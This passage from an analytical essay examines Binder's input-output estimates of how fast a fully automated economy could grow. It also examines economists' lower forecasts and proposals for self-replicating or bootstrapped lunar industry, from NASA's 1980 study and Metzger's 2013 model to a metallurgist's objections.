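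If the same machines run for twice as many hours, each dollar of capital produces twice as much, so k falls to 0.5 and g rises to 0.6/0.5 − 0.1 = 1.1. The doubling time falls to under eight months. If machines age mainly with time rather than use, the extra hours add little wear, which is why they raise growth so much.

The formula also explains why economies don't grow like this today. Suppose people consume four-fifths, or $48, of the $60 left after materials and fuel. Replacing worn machines takes $10 of the remaining $12, which leaves $2 for new machines, so the economy grows by 2% a year.

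A real economy makes thousands of goods, and making each one requires others. Steelmakers need electricity, power companies need steel, and both need buildings. The US government publishes input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and added figures for the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He also added two new industries, robots and data centres, and had every other industry pay them instead of workers.

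The calculation then becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is a list of how much each industry produces. The tables A, D and K hold the materials, the replacement parts and the capital goods that each industry needs per unit of its output. Everything an industry makes has to go to one of those three uses. Only one growth rate allows every industry to expand together with nothing left over, and the solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

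If plants run around the clock except for maintenance, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.788 a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in under 11 months and be 2.2 times as large after a year. He calls this level of use "emergency" because it resembles wartime production. At the hours plants run today, the rate is 0.56 and the doubling time is about 15 months.

In an economy growing this fast, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2%. Binder also ran the calculation for other industrial countries and got similar growth rates, so the result isn't specific to the US.

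### What slows it down

The table shows how the growth rate changes when Binder makes one assumption at a time less favourable. In every row, plants run around the clock.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000, with a middling estimate of computing needs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
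| Mines and oil and gas wells need five times the capital | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Buildings take two years to become useful, equipment six months | 0.46 | 18 months |
| All power is nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All power is solar, with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

None of these changes brings growth down to anything like today's rate, which is Binder's main point, but some reduce it more than he suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, although in his own table it cuts growth by more than 40%.

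Ten times may also not be the worst case. Binder bases the amount of computing needed to replace a person on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. On the middle estimate, one $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the server would replace one or two, and would take years to pay for itself. Binder expects AI to keep getting cheaper to run, so this would probably delay the growth rather than prevent it.

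Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron is plentiful. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, roughly twice as much if the ore is half as rich. Copper is the worst case among the major metals. Mined ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now.

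This holds only while there is still ore to mine. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal is mostly locked inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so industry on Earth could work around a shortage of copper ore.

Oil would run short first. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. So a growing economy would have to switch to electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, which need more capital for the same energy.

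Binder also combines several of these effects and gets growth of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 14 months. If a moderate share of output goes to consumption, growth falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to 26 months. However, this combination only doubles the capital that mines and wells need, which by itself lowers growth to 0.70, whereas a full switch to solar lowers it to 0.45. Applying the delays and consumption to the solar economy in roughly the same proportions gives a doubling time of about three years. This is still very fast, and it is probably a fairer central figure for an economy that can't rely on fossil fuels and hasn't improved its technology.

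Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing, and at 0.8 a year the economy could have grown almost fivefold during a two-year project. If all capital takes a time L to become useful, then

g × e^(gL) = g₀

where g₀ is the growth rate without delays. If g₀ is 0.8, a delay of six months reduces growth to about 0.6, and a delay of two years reduces it to about 0.38. Making the machines twice as productive, so that g₀ is 1.6, would then raise growth only to about 0.54. Once building is slow, better machines don't help very much.

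Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most buildings in three to six months. The average delay between installing materials and finishing the building would be about half that, because builders install materials throughout construction.

### Getting there from today's economy

These figures all describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools, so the country would have to rebuild its industry first. Binder modelled this transition with a simplified version of the tables and found that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again two years later. He treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs it and generating more takes a lot of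 capital.

The shift would take longer if construction were slow or people saved little. With a 30% savings rate and a one-year delay before new capital can be used, the first doubling of electricity takes nearly seven years. Tearing down houses and shops for parts would barely help, since people are using most of them and little of what they contain is suited to a factory.

Binder also considers a simple version in which investors build a separate robot economy alongside the ordinary one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP in the robot economy every year, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. As with a lunar seed, the starting size matters much less than the doubling time.

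### Could it go faster?

A common objection to input-output tables is that they hold production methods fixed. The 2017 figures describe how American firms made things when workers were expensive, borrowing was cheap and oil was available. If any of that changed, firms would change their methods, and economists would normally expect the change to be large.

Binder agrees, but thinks the correction mostly makes growth faster. He removed the offices, vehicle cabs and personnel departments that exist only because companies employ people. He assumed that AI would run ordinary plants more like the best ones. He also let firms buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since there is little reason to make a machine last 30 years if the economy will be a billion times larger by then. Finally, he let them use more labour in place of equipment, since robots would make labour cheap.

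Using older tables, he also calculated that the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 one if its labour had been free. American manufacturers have since replaced many workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. A robot economy might therefore grow faster with some of the old methods.

Putting these changes together, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is much less certain than the one-year figure. He is most confident about removing the offices, which shortens the doubling time only to about nine and a half months. The rest depends on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and how closely a 1947 product resembles a modern one. He also assumes that regulatory delays disappear, and he didn't redo the estimates of resource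 depletion.

Binder then asks what physics would allow, starting with energy. The time an energy system takes to generate the energy used to build it limits how fast an economy running on it can grow. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days. With today's methods and prices, Binder finds that an electricity system built from solar panels takes about 1.6 years to pay back everything that goes into it, which would make it the slowest part of a fully electric economy.

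Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a minimal system that would last only one year. It has a light-absorbing layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, a protective film, light wiring and iron-air batteries. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. It also takes energy to build the factories that make the panels, and to produce the materials that spend days in furnaces or on lorries. Including this energy, Binder gets a doubling time of about 16 days, and between 9 and 23 days for other versions of the system.

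These are limits on energy supply, not economic forecasts. The design relies on a kind of solar cell that no company makes at scale, and the known reserves of two of its ingredients, iodine and caesium, would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power supply. Binder also says that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, may be harder to multiply than solar panels.

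Chips are the most serious technical gap in his series. Some readers expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, because chip plants take years to build and depend on a few specialised suppliers. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, so it could build extra plants early to offset the long construction times. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his transition model. He also treats the US as a closed economy, which assumes it could make everything it now imports, including the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, by the methods its own factories use. Because all the robots need chips, the objection stands until someone studies chip production in detail.

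### Who would buy it, and who would allow it?

Even if factories could double every year, growth would still depend on demand for their products, and demand for any one product, such as cars, is limited.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This is a little over three doublings, so ordinary demand could sustain annual doubling for three or four years, or somewhat longer once people wanted luxuries such as custom-built mansions. After that, growth would depend on demand with no obvious limit, such as demand for weapons in an arms race or for ever more computing.

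Binder expects rivalry to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, and one did so while the other consumed half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. That gap would matter to a government concerned with military power. Consumption also needn't suffer for long, because output and consumption would both double every 20 months in an economy that reinvested half its output.

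He uses the same argument against regulation. Any country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so some country would eventually allow them. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, describes restraint as unstable for this reason. This would make a worldwide ban hard to keep, but growth could still be slow in a country that allowed the robots, since it might depend on foreign chips or ores that others refused to sell. Rules and permits could also lengthen building times, and the delay formula shows how much that would slow growth.

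Some tasks may also be impossible to automate. Binder responds that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. In theory, this allows for the first four doublings, but it assumes that office workers can learn the remaining task, whatever it is, and that they live near the factories.

### Why economists forecast so much less

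Most economists expect much slower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, slightly above most official projections.

Binder argues that economists forecast low growth because they assume full automation won't happen. That is probably true of many of them, but the survey shows it isn't the whole explanation. The economists also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all human software engineers and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. They gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. Their 80% range was 1.0% to 7.0%, and at 7% the economy would double in ten years.

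Part of the gap comes from measurement. Binder counts physical output, while the economists were forecasting GDP, which values goods at their prices. If robots made goods very cheap, goods would make up a shrinking share of GDP, and its growth would depend more on whatever stayed scarce, such as services that people want from other people. But measurement can't explain the whole gap. Manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities make up a little under a fifth of US GDP, so if they all doubled in a year, GDP would rise by nearly a fifth even if nothing else grew.

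The rest of the gap comes from different views of how quickly a new ability changes the economy. The economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and factories. They also mentioned ageing populations and trade wars, and several noted that no developed country has ever sustained growth above 10%. Binder replies that AGI's spread would be more like the arrival of millions of skilled workers than the adoption of a new machine, because an AGI could work out for itself how to fit into a business. He adds that slow adoption would only delay the explosion in growth.

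The economists' precedents are limited because they all come from economies that couldn't manufacture their workers. But Binder's tables can't show whether or when anyone will build the robot economy. Grilo (2026) argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

The economists may also be less certain than their medians suggest. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rapid AI progress would lead to growth of at least 10% a year in advanced economies in 2050. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years, which is still several times slower than in Binder's central case.

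### From Earth to the Moon

Every number in Binder's tables comes from Earth, where a factory has rich ores, air, water and a huge existing industry around it. The formula g = (1 − a)/k − d would apply equally to a lunar factory, but nearly every input would have a different value.

| Input | On Earth | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and energy used up (a) | Concentrated ores, cheap carbon, air and water | Regolith in place of rich ores, little carbon, water mainly as polar ice |
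| Capital per unit of output (k) | Open-air plants, cooled by air or water, with a few hours of power storage | Equipment built for vacuum, with radiators for cooling and, away from the poles, power for a two-week night |
| Wear (d) | Rust, weather and ordinary use | Abrasive dust and extreme temperature swings |
| Delay before capital is useful (L) | Months | Months, plus launch and landing for anything imported |
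| Labour | Robots at the price of a car, with people to do what they can't | Robots that also need a flight to the Moon, with operators on Earth to help |
| Starting capital | About $34 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure in the US alone | Whatever the first ships land |

Some of the changes would help, since nothing rusts on the Moon and low gravity allows lighter structures. But growth depends on the output left after materials, fuel and repairs, so it can disappear quickly. If the invented economy that doubled every 17 months needed three times as much capital for the same output on the Moon, and its machines wore out twice as fast, its growth rate would be 0.6/3 − 0.2, which is zero. All of its output would go into materials, fuel and repairs, leaving nothing to build a second factory.

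## The space engineers' case: growing lunar industry from a small seed

A lunar factory can grow if its machines produce a lot for their weight, or if Earth keeps sending the parts that are hardest to make. Space engineers have worked on both approaches since 1980, and the first load they propose to land has shrunk from 100 tonnes to under 8, mostly because they gave up on landing a complete factory.

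### The 1980 NASA design

One team spent the ten weeks of NASA's 1980 summer study designing self-replicating factories. Freitas and Gilbreath set out two designs. In the first, a factory makes three complete copies of itself and then switches to making products. Each copy does the same, so after three generations there are 40 factories. Each factory might need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

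The second design, the one people still cite, grows instead of copying itself. A 100-tonne seed lands and spends its first working year unpacking. Mining robots level the ground, and five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into slabs of basalt, which form a round platform 120 metres across. The mining robots then dig a ring-shaped pit around the platform and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and lasers shape these into parts, and assembly robots put them together. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. The mining robots fill the inner edge of the pit with waste as they dig outwards, and the pavers extend the platform over it.

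| Part of the 1980 seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Fabrication machines | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, transport and repair robots, and warehouse | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

Three-quarters of the gap between the low and high totals comes from the chemical plant, whose mass the team could estimate only to within a factor of five. The low estimate for fabrication equipment, 137 kilograms, looks far too small for machines that must shape 100 tonnes of parts a year. Neither total includes the 3 tonnes of equipment the team listed for making electronics. The team called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

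The team also chose the doubling time instead of deriving it. They assumed the seed would make its own mass in one working year, then estimated how heavy the machines would have to be to do that.

Their most striking figure is an output of over a million tonnes a year after ten working years. The team's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night, so reaching that output would take 20 calendar years.

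The figure also depends on every factory helping to build the next one. One factory takes a working year to build a second, two take half that time to build a third, three take a third of it to build a fourth, and so on. The number of factories therefore doubles about every 17 calendar months. If each factory built its copy alone, the number would double every two years, and output after 20 years would be 51,200 tonnes a year, a twenty-fourth as much.

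The team wanted to test the idea on Earth first, in four steps. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, the robot would make other products too. Third, it would get only metal bars and sheets, so it would also have to make the parts and the machines that produce them. Finally, it would get only soil and ore. Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory.

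Freitas and Zachary explained why the later steps are hard. When designers find a part the factory can't make, they have to add a machine that makes it, and that machine may contain other parts the factory can't make. They hoped this process would converge on a manageable list, with perhaps 4 to 10% of the mass coming from Earth as "vitamin parts" such as chips and ball bearings. But they admitted nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

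### Shortening the parts list

Later designers tried to reduce what the factory has to make. Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed casting almost everything. In the 2002 design that Freitas and Merkle describe, a furnace melts regolith, separates the metals and pours them into moulds of baked soil. Castings can serve as new moulds, so the process reproduces its own tools, while a factory that relies on lasers has to be able to make lasers.

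Chirikjian chose to control the robots with relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much easier to make than chips. The first delivery would weigh only 5 to 10 tonnes and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use these to build the full factory, which would cover about a square kilometre.

Each factory would spread by packing a finished copy into an iron casing and firing it across the Moon from an electromagnetic gun. The Moon has no air to slow the casing, so it would hit the ground about as fast as it left the gun, and the factory inside would have to survive the impact.

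Freitas and Merkle report that Chirikjian's group tested pieces of the design with NASA funding in 2003 and 2004. The group built toy robots that assembled copies of themselves from ready-made modules. In related work, they had a robot arm copy a simple control circuit built from Lego blocks with transistors inside. This work is roughly the first step of the 1980 plan. Chirikjian concluded that a lunar factory was feasible and that engineers could develop the technology in ten to forty years, or between 2014 and 2044.

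Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before the factory starts copying itself. Starting small saves on launches, but the 3.3 doublings needed to reach 100 tonnes delay the first copy.

Ellery simplifies the task by using few materials. The main one would be aluminium from the bright lunar highlands, together with iron from the mineral ilmenite, and nickel and cobalt from asteroid metal buried in the Moon. Ellery's group has extracted alumina, the raw material for aluminium, from simulated lunar soil. It has also 3D-printed electric motors, which are a good test of whether a printer can make the parts that move a robot as well as its frames and casings.

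Ellery's factory still can't make everything from ordinary lunar rock. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), full physical closure requires the asteroid material. That paper also favours nuclear reactors that draw on lunar resources, since they run through the night, but the factory would then also have to build a nuclear industry.

### Metzger's model: landing less than a factory

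Philip Metzger, a physicist then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three colleagues took the idea of a small first delivery much further. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes landing a few machines that can't copy themselves, then improving the industry on the Moon until it can copy itself.

The first machines would be high quality because people would build them on Earth. These machines would then build a worse second generation out of poor mixed alloys, and each later generation would be better than the last. Metzger and colleagues compare this to advancing from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s in a few decades. They expect progress to be faster than it was on Earth because engineers already understand the technology and can send up the most difficult parts.

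The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes.

| Equipment | Number | Total mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 3D printers | 8 | 2,028 |
| Power distribution and backup | 1 | 2,000 |
| Chemical plants, one for gases and one for solids such as plastics | 2 | 1,526 |
| Metal refinery | 1 | 1,038 |
| Humanoid robots | 3 | 450 |
| Excavators | 5 | 445 |
| Solar cell maker | 1 | 188 |

The eight printers each make half a kilogram of parts an hour, for a total of 4 kilograms an hour. The robots assemble the parts and look after the other machines.

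Metzger and colleagues describe the quality of each generation with a "crudeness factor". Poor alloy is weak, so a machine needs more of it to be strong enough. A crudeness factor of 2.5 means a machine weighs 2.5 times as much as the same machine from Earth, so it takes 2.5 times as long to print.

| Generation | Crudeness factor | New abilities | Electronics | Control of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
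| 1 | 1 (built on Earth) | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All from Earth | By operators, mostly on Earth |
| 2 | 2.5 | More output of the same materials | From Earth, in finished boxes | By operators |
| 2.5 (works alongside 2) | 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Crude parts made locally, the rest from Earth | By operators |
| 3 | 1.5 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips from Earth | By operators, with trials of autonomy |
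| 4 | 1 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95% local | Robots under close supervision |
| 5 | 1 | Large-scale production, chips, complete robots | 99% local | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6 | 1 | Everything it needs | 100% local | Almost no human control |

The big investments come in the middle generations. The third generation makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, and the fourth uses it to build dust-free laboratories for making computer chips. The fifth sets aside material for six spacecraft, which carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt to start another industry there.

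Early on, people on Earth would steer the robots. To cope with the signal delay, an operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot on the Moon would imitate what the operator did. But steering 100,000 robots around the clock would take several hundred thousand people, and the longer delay would make steering impractical in the asteroid belt. So the plan needs robots that gradually learn to work alone. Metzger and colleagues thought robots with roughly the learning ability of a mouse would be enough by the end of the plan, and expected these by 2030.

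### The two headline results

In the cheaper case, 12 tonnes land on the Moon over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, 41 tonnes land, and the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots.

The printers run at full capacity in the faster case and average half that rate in the cheaper one, to leave time for experiments and for slow robots to catch up with assembly. Halving the printers' output makes the final industry about 250 times smaller, because the loss compounds with every generation.

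The 12-tonne case gets most of the attention, but it grows slowly. Going from 7.7 tonnes to 156 takes 4.3 doublings. That is one doubling every four or five years over the 20 years Metzger and colleagues give for the whole process, or one every three years if each of the six steps takes two years, as in their main runs. On the same two assumptions, the 41-tonne case doubles every 12 to 20 months. The tiny launch mass and annual doubling therefore come from two different runs of the model.

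In the cheaper case, the industry stays at around 100 tonnes for several generations before it grows rapidly. Metzger and colleagues note that the 1980 seed had the same mass, and suggest that 100 tonnes may be about the right size for industry to "ignite". The match is weak evidence, since the 1980 team chose 100 tonnes partly for convenience and the plateau depends on a decision to run the printers at half speed.

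### How long one generation takes

The time for one set to make the next is

time = (mass of a set × crudeness factor) / (number of printers × print rate × duty cycle)

The duty cycle is the share of the time when there is enough sunlight to work. Metzger and colleagues use 70% for the best sites near the poles and 40% nearer the equator. For the first generation at a polar site, with printers running at 0.5 kilograms an hour, the calculation is

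7,675 × 2.5 / (8 × 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 6,850 hours

or a little over nine months. This slightly overstates the time, because the first sets get their electronics and robots from Earth. Leaving those out saves about a month.

However, the printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues wrote the paper printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At 0.10 kilograms an hour, the same step would take 3.9 years.

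| Print rate per printer | First generation, 70% duty cycle | First generation, 40% duty cycle | A later set with no crudeness penalty, 70% duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg an hour | 9 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 0.1 kg an hour | 3.9 years | 6.8 years | 19 months |

The print rate also explains why this model grows much faster than the 1980 design. The 1980 seed makes half its own mass per calendar year. The 2013 set makes 3.2 times its own mass per year if it prints 0.5 kilograms an hour, but only 0.64 times at 0.1 kilograms an hour, which is close to the 1980 pace.

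Metzger and colleagues warn that slow printers could stretch each generation to ten years. That is much longer than 3.9 years and seems to describe a set with two or three printers instead of eight. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, two printers would need about 12 years and three would need eight to nine.

Adding more printers helps up to a point, but each one is also something the next generation has to make. If a set were almost all printers, its reproduction time would be close to the time one printer takes to print its own weight. For a 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time, the paper gives about three months. This is a mistake:

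300 / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 4,290 hours

which is nearly six months. With the crudeness factor of 2.5, it is about 15 months, not the seven and a half in the paper. Three months would be correct for a printer twice as fast. The error doesn't affect the two headline results, which use a print rate of 0.5, but it means that adding slow printers would help only about half as much as the paper suggests.

The refinery also limits the first set. The refinery and plastics plant together produce 4.15 kilograms an hour, barely more than the printers use, so doubling the printers' speed would require a second refinery and a second plastics plant. The set would then weigh about 9.5 tonnes, and the first step would take about six months, instead of the four and a half expected from faster printers alone.

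The refinery's power also looks low, at 10 kilowatts for 3.15 kilograms of metal an hour, or about 3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Shubov puts simple aluminium production at 80 megajoules, or 22 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram. At that rate the refinery would need 70 kilowatts, more than the 64 kilowatts the whole set uses. Mirrors would supply some of the energy as heat, and iron takes less electricity than aluminium, so the gap may be smaller. From the second generation on, the model has far more solar power than it needs, so a shortage would mainly affect the start.

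### What the growth depends on

Metzger and colleagues varied their assumptions to see which ones affected the results most, and sunlight was one of them. Cutting the duty cycle (the share of time the machines work) from 70% to 40% reduces the industry's growth by more than a factor of ten. The loss is this large because it compounds, as it does when the printers run at half speed. So a site near the equator would be much worse than a polar ridge, unless it had nuclear power.

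Print speed matters as much. Metzger and colleagues say printing would have to become at least four times faster to get reproduction times of a few months. They don't think printers alone could reach that speed, so they suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in aluminium or iron. They expect this to reach 1 kilogram an hour, though robots would have to grind and polish the castings afterwards.

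This brings their design closer to Chirikjian's, and an ordinary factory would make the same choice. Shubov writes that most industrial machines produce their own mass in a few days, while the 300-kilogram printer takes months. The industrial machines are faster because each does only one job, such as rolling pipe. A designer can therefore land a light seed of a few slow machines that make almost anything, or a heavy seed of many specialised machines that doubles sooner.

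The mass that must be landed from Earth also depends on how fast the robots work. In the model, a robot needs about four weeks to assemble one machine in the first generation and about eight in the last, because the machines become more complicated. If the robots work at a third of this speed, the early industry needs more of them, and Earth has to supply them. The total landed mass then rises from 41 tonnes to about 83. Metzger and colleagues reply that the project could instead keep launches down by taking another six to eight years.

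The plan's most critical assumption is that electronics can be made on the Moon. They make up only 5% of the mass of the first set, but at that share an industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics, roughly 50 times the total mass the plan lands on the Moon. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip-making, the mass imported from Earth grew exponentially along with the industry. SpaceX's plan to keep importing chips has the same weakness.

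Metzger and colleagues extrapolate beyond the sixth generation by assuming that the industry's energy use triples every year. It would then pass that of the United States in 11 years and reach a million times as much about 12 years after that. Tripling is possible if a mature set can print its own mass in four months, as it can at 0.5 kilograms an hour. At 0.1 kilograms an hour it takes 19 months, which is too slow to triple every year. Metzger and colleagues think the ice at the Moon's poles would run short, so most of this growth would have to happen in the asteroid belt.

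### A network instead of a self-replicator

Metzger and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "self-replicator", which to them means one complete set of machines that sits in one place, builds another complete set somewhere else, and then starts again. They point out that no company works like this, and neither do living things, since a species can copy itself only because many other species provide its food and break down its waste, each on its own schedule.

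They prefer a network of specialised sites with transport between them to self-replicators, each of which would need its own chip plant. A single laboratory could make all the chips on the Moon, and rovers could carry them to wherever robots are being built. Engineers could build the laboratory larger than necessary at first, to leave room for growth and spread its cost over more output.

Metzger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the solar system as a whole. They expect its regions to trade with each other, because metals are easiest to get in the asteroid belt, and water and other substances that evaporate easily are mostly further out.

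This is a good argument, and it fits how industry on Earth works. But a network needs roads, rovers and landing pads, and it would make industry across the whole Moon depend on a few sites. The 1980 team saw an advantage in building complete factories far apart, because a second one would survive if an accident destroyed the first or its local minerals ran out. A network could protect itself against losing a site by having two chip laboratories, but this would give up some of the savings.

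Metzger and colleagues say that their model also leaves out the network, because it multiplies standard sets and ignores economies of scale. They consider this conservative, since large plants are usually more efficient than small ones. But the model omits the mass of whatever connects the sites, so overall it could be either conservative or optimistic.

### What the model leaves out

Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that their biggest omissions are the costs of developing the technology and paying the operators on Earth, and they call their assessment very rough. They did estimate the cost of launches to low Earth orbit. At $10,000 a kilogram, with four kilograms launched to orbit for every kilogram landed on the Moon, a 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion to launch, and a 12-tonne seed about half a billion.

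Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 480*, puts the cost of delivering the 12 to 41 tonnes to the Moon on Starship at $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. Clark presents this as cheaper than people think, and it is cheap by the standards of space programmes, but the figure covers only delivery.

Design could cost much more. Shubov thinks designing just the system that shapes metal and assembles machines might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. At $200,000 a year, 100,000 expert-years would cost $20 billion. If AI could do most of that engineering, design would cost far less, and the economic case for an automated economy would also strengthen the space engineers' case.

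The model also makes little allowance for breakdowns. Most machines retire at the end of their generation, and Metzger and colleagues argue that if some new ones failed, the old ones could stay in service. That works in later generations, when there are many machines of each kind. The first set has only one refinery and one solar cell maker, with no older machines to replace them. If the refinery failed, production of new metal would stop until a robot fixed it or a rocket brought another.

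Another weakness is that the model mostly tracks mass. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) analyses a starting set with the same 64.36-kilowatt load. It begins with a growth rule much like Binder's, in which an industry grows by the new plant it makes and reinvests, minus the plant that wears out. It then requires every important class of part to pass its own test, because extra steel doesn't help a factory grow if it has no motors. Metzger and colleagues do track electronics separately, but their model treats motors, bearings and seals mostly as mass for the printers to produce.

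*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* is more cautious about the order of development. Robots could put up solar arrays, towers, tanks and imported reactors well before they could make the working parts of any of them. A few decades of engineering could plausibly link the separate production processes for a limited range of products. In the meantime, industry could grow around imported modules, provided that planners account for the imports.

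*Yes, We Can Build Industry in Space* (Morris 2016), an article in Fortune, describes a 2016 proposal by Metzger, by then at the University of Central Florida. He estimated that the project would take 3 to 12% of NASA's annual budget for three decades, along with private investment. NASA was then spending about $19 billion a year, so its share would come to between $17 billion and $70 billion, at least 30 times the cost of launching 12 tonnes in the 2013 paper. Metzger wrote that the main challenge is "neither technology nor cost but simply convincing people it is realistic". That is hard to reconcile with the model, in which growth depends on printing several times faster than the machines of its day and on robots that can build a chip plant.

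## The sceptics' case: a factory depends on the whole industry behind it

Some people who have worked in industry doubt that a small set of machines could make every part of a factory. Marinko (2026), a metallurgist who spent his career in industrial process engineering, argues in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that accounts of self-replication usually give the hardest step a single sentence, in which the machine "mines local material and builds a copy". He is writing about probes that would copy themselves from star to star, so some of his objections may not apply to a factory on the Moon.

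### Marinko's four problems, and which of them reach the Moon

Marinko thinks digging up rock is easy and the difficulty begins with concentrating the useful minerals, a step called beneficiation. Processing plants on Earth use gravity, water and air for this, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Magnets or electric charge could sort the grains instead, but nobody has done that in weightlessness on an industrial scale, and both methods work poorly on fine, clinging dust. The Moon is an easier case because even a sixth of Earth's gravity makes heavy grains settle and slag float on molten metal, though dust and the shortage of water are still problems there.

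The next problem is getting metal out of the concentrated ore, which takes a hot, chemically aggressive furnace. The furnace needs a heat-resistant (refractory) lining, and making that lining takes another furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop with a real flowsheet, a full account of what goes into and comes out of every step.

Readers suggested melting the metal while a magnetic field holds it in mid-air. In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) agreed that this would work for melting and casting metallic nickel-iron, although the exposed melt would radiate heat that a lined furnace keeps in. It doesn't help with ore, in which the iron is bound to oxygen. He also raised an alternative used by the Swedish firm Höganäs, which has for decades turned iron oxide into iron powder without melting it. Manufacturers press and bake the powder into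 parts. But this process also needs lined furnaces, as well as hydrogen or carbon.

This objection is weaker on the Moon, since a rocket could deliver the first linings and some replacements. But linings are heavy and wear out, so a growing industry would soon have to make its own. Abelard Lindsey, a reader with experience of making flat-panel displays, passed on a chemist friend's view that the refractory problem was difficult but solvable within a decade or two. Marinko accepted that as fair.

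His third problem is closure. Marinko points out that the few per cent the 1980 NASA team planned to import are the hardest items to make: chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Almost all electrical wire is insulated with plastic, which comes from oil. Glass, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle, and coating thin wire with them takes entirely different processes. Readers replied that asteroids contain plenty of carbon for making plastics, and he conceded the point. This helps less on the Moon, which has little carbon.

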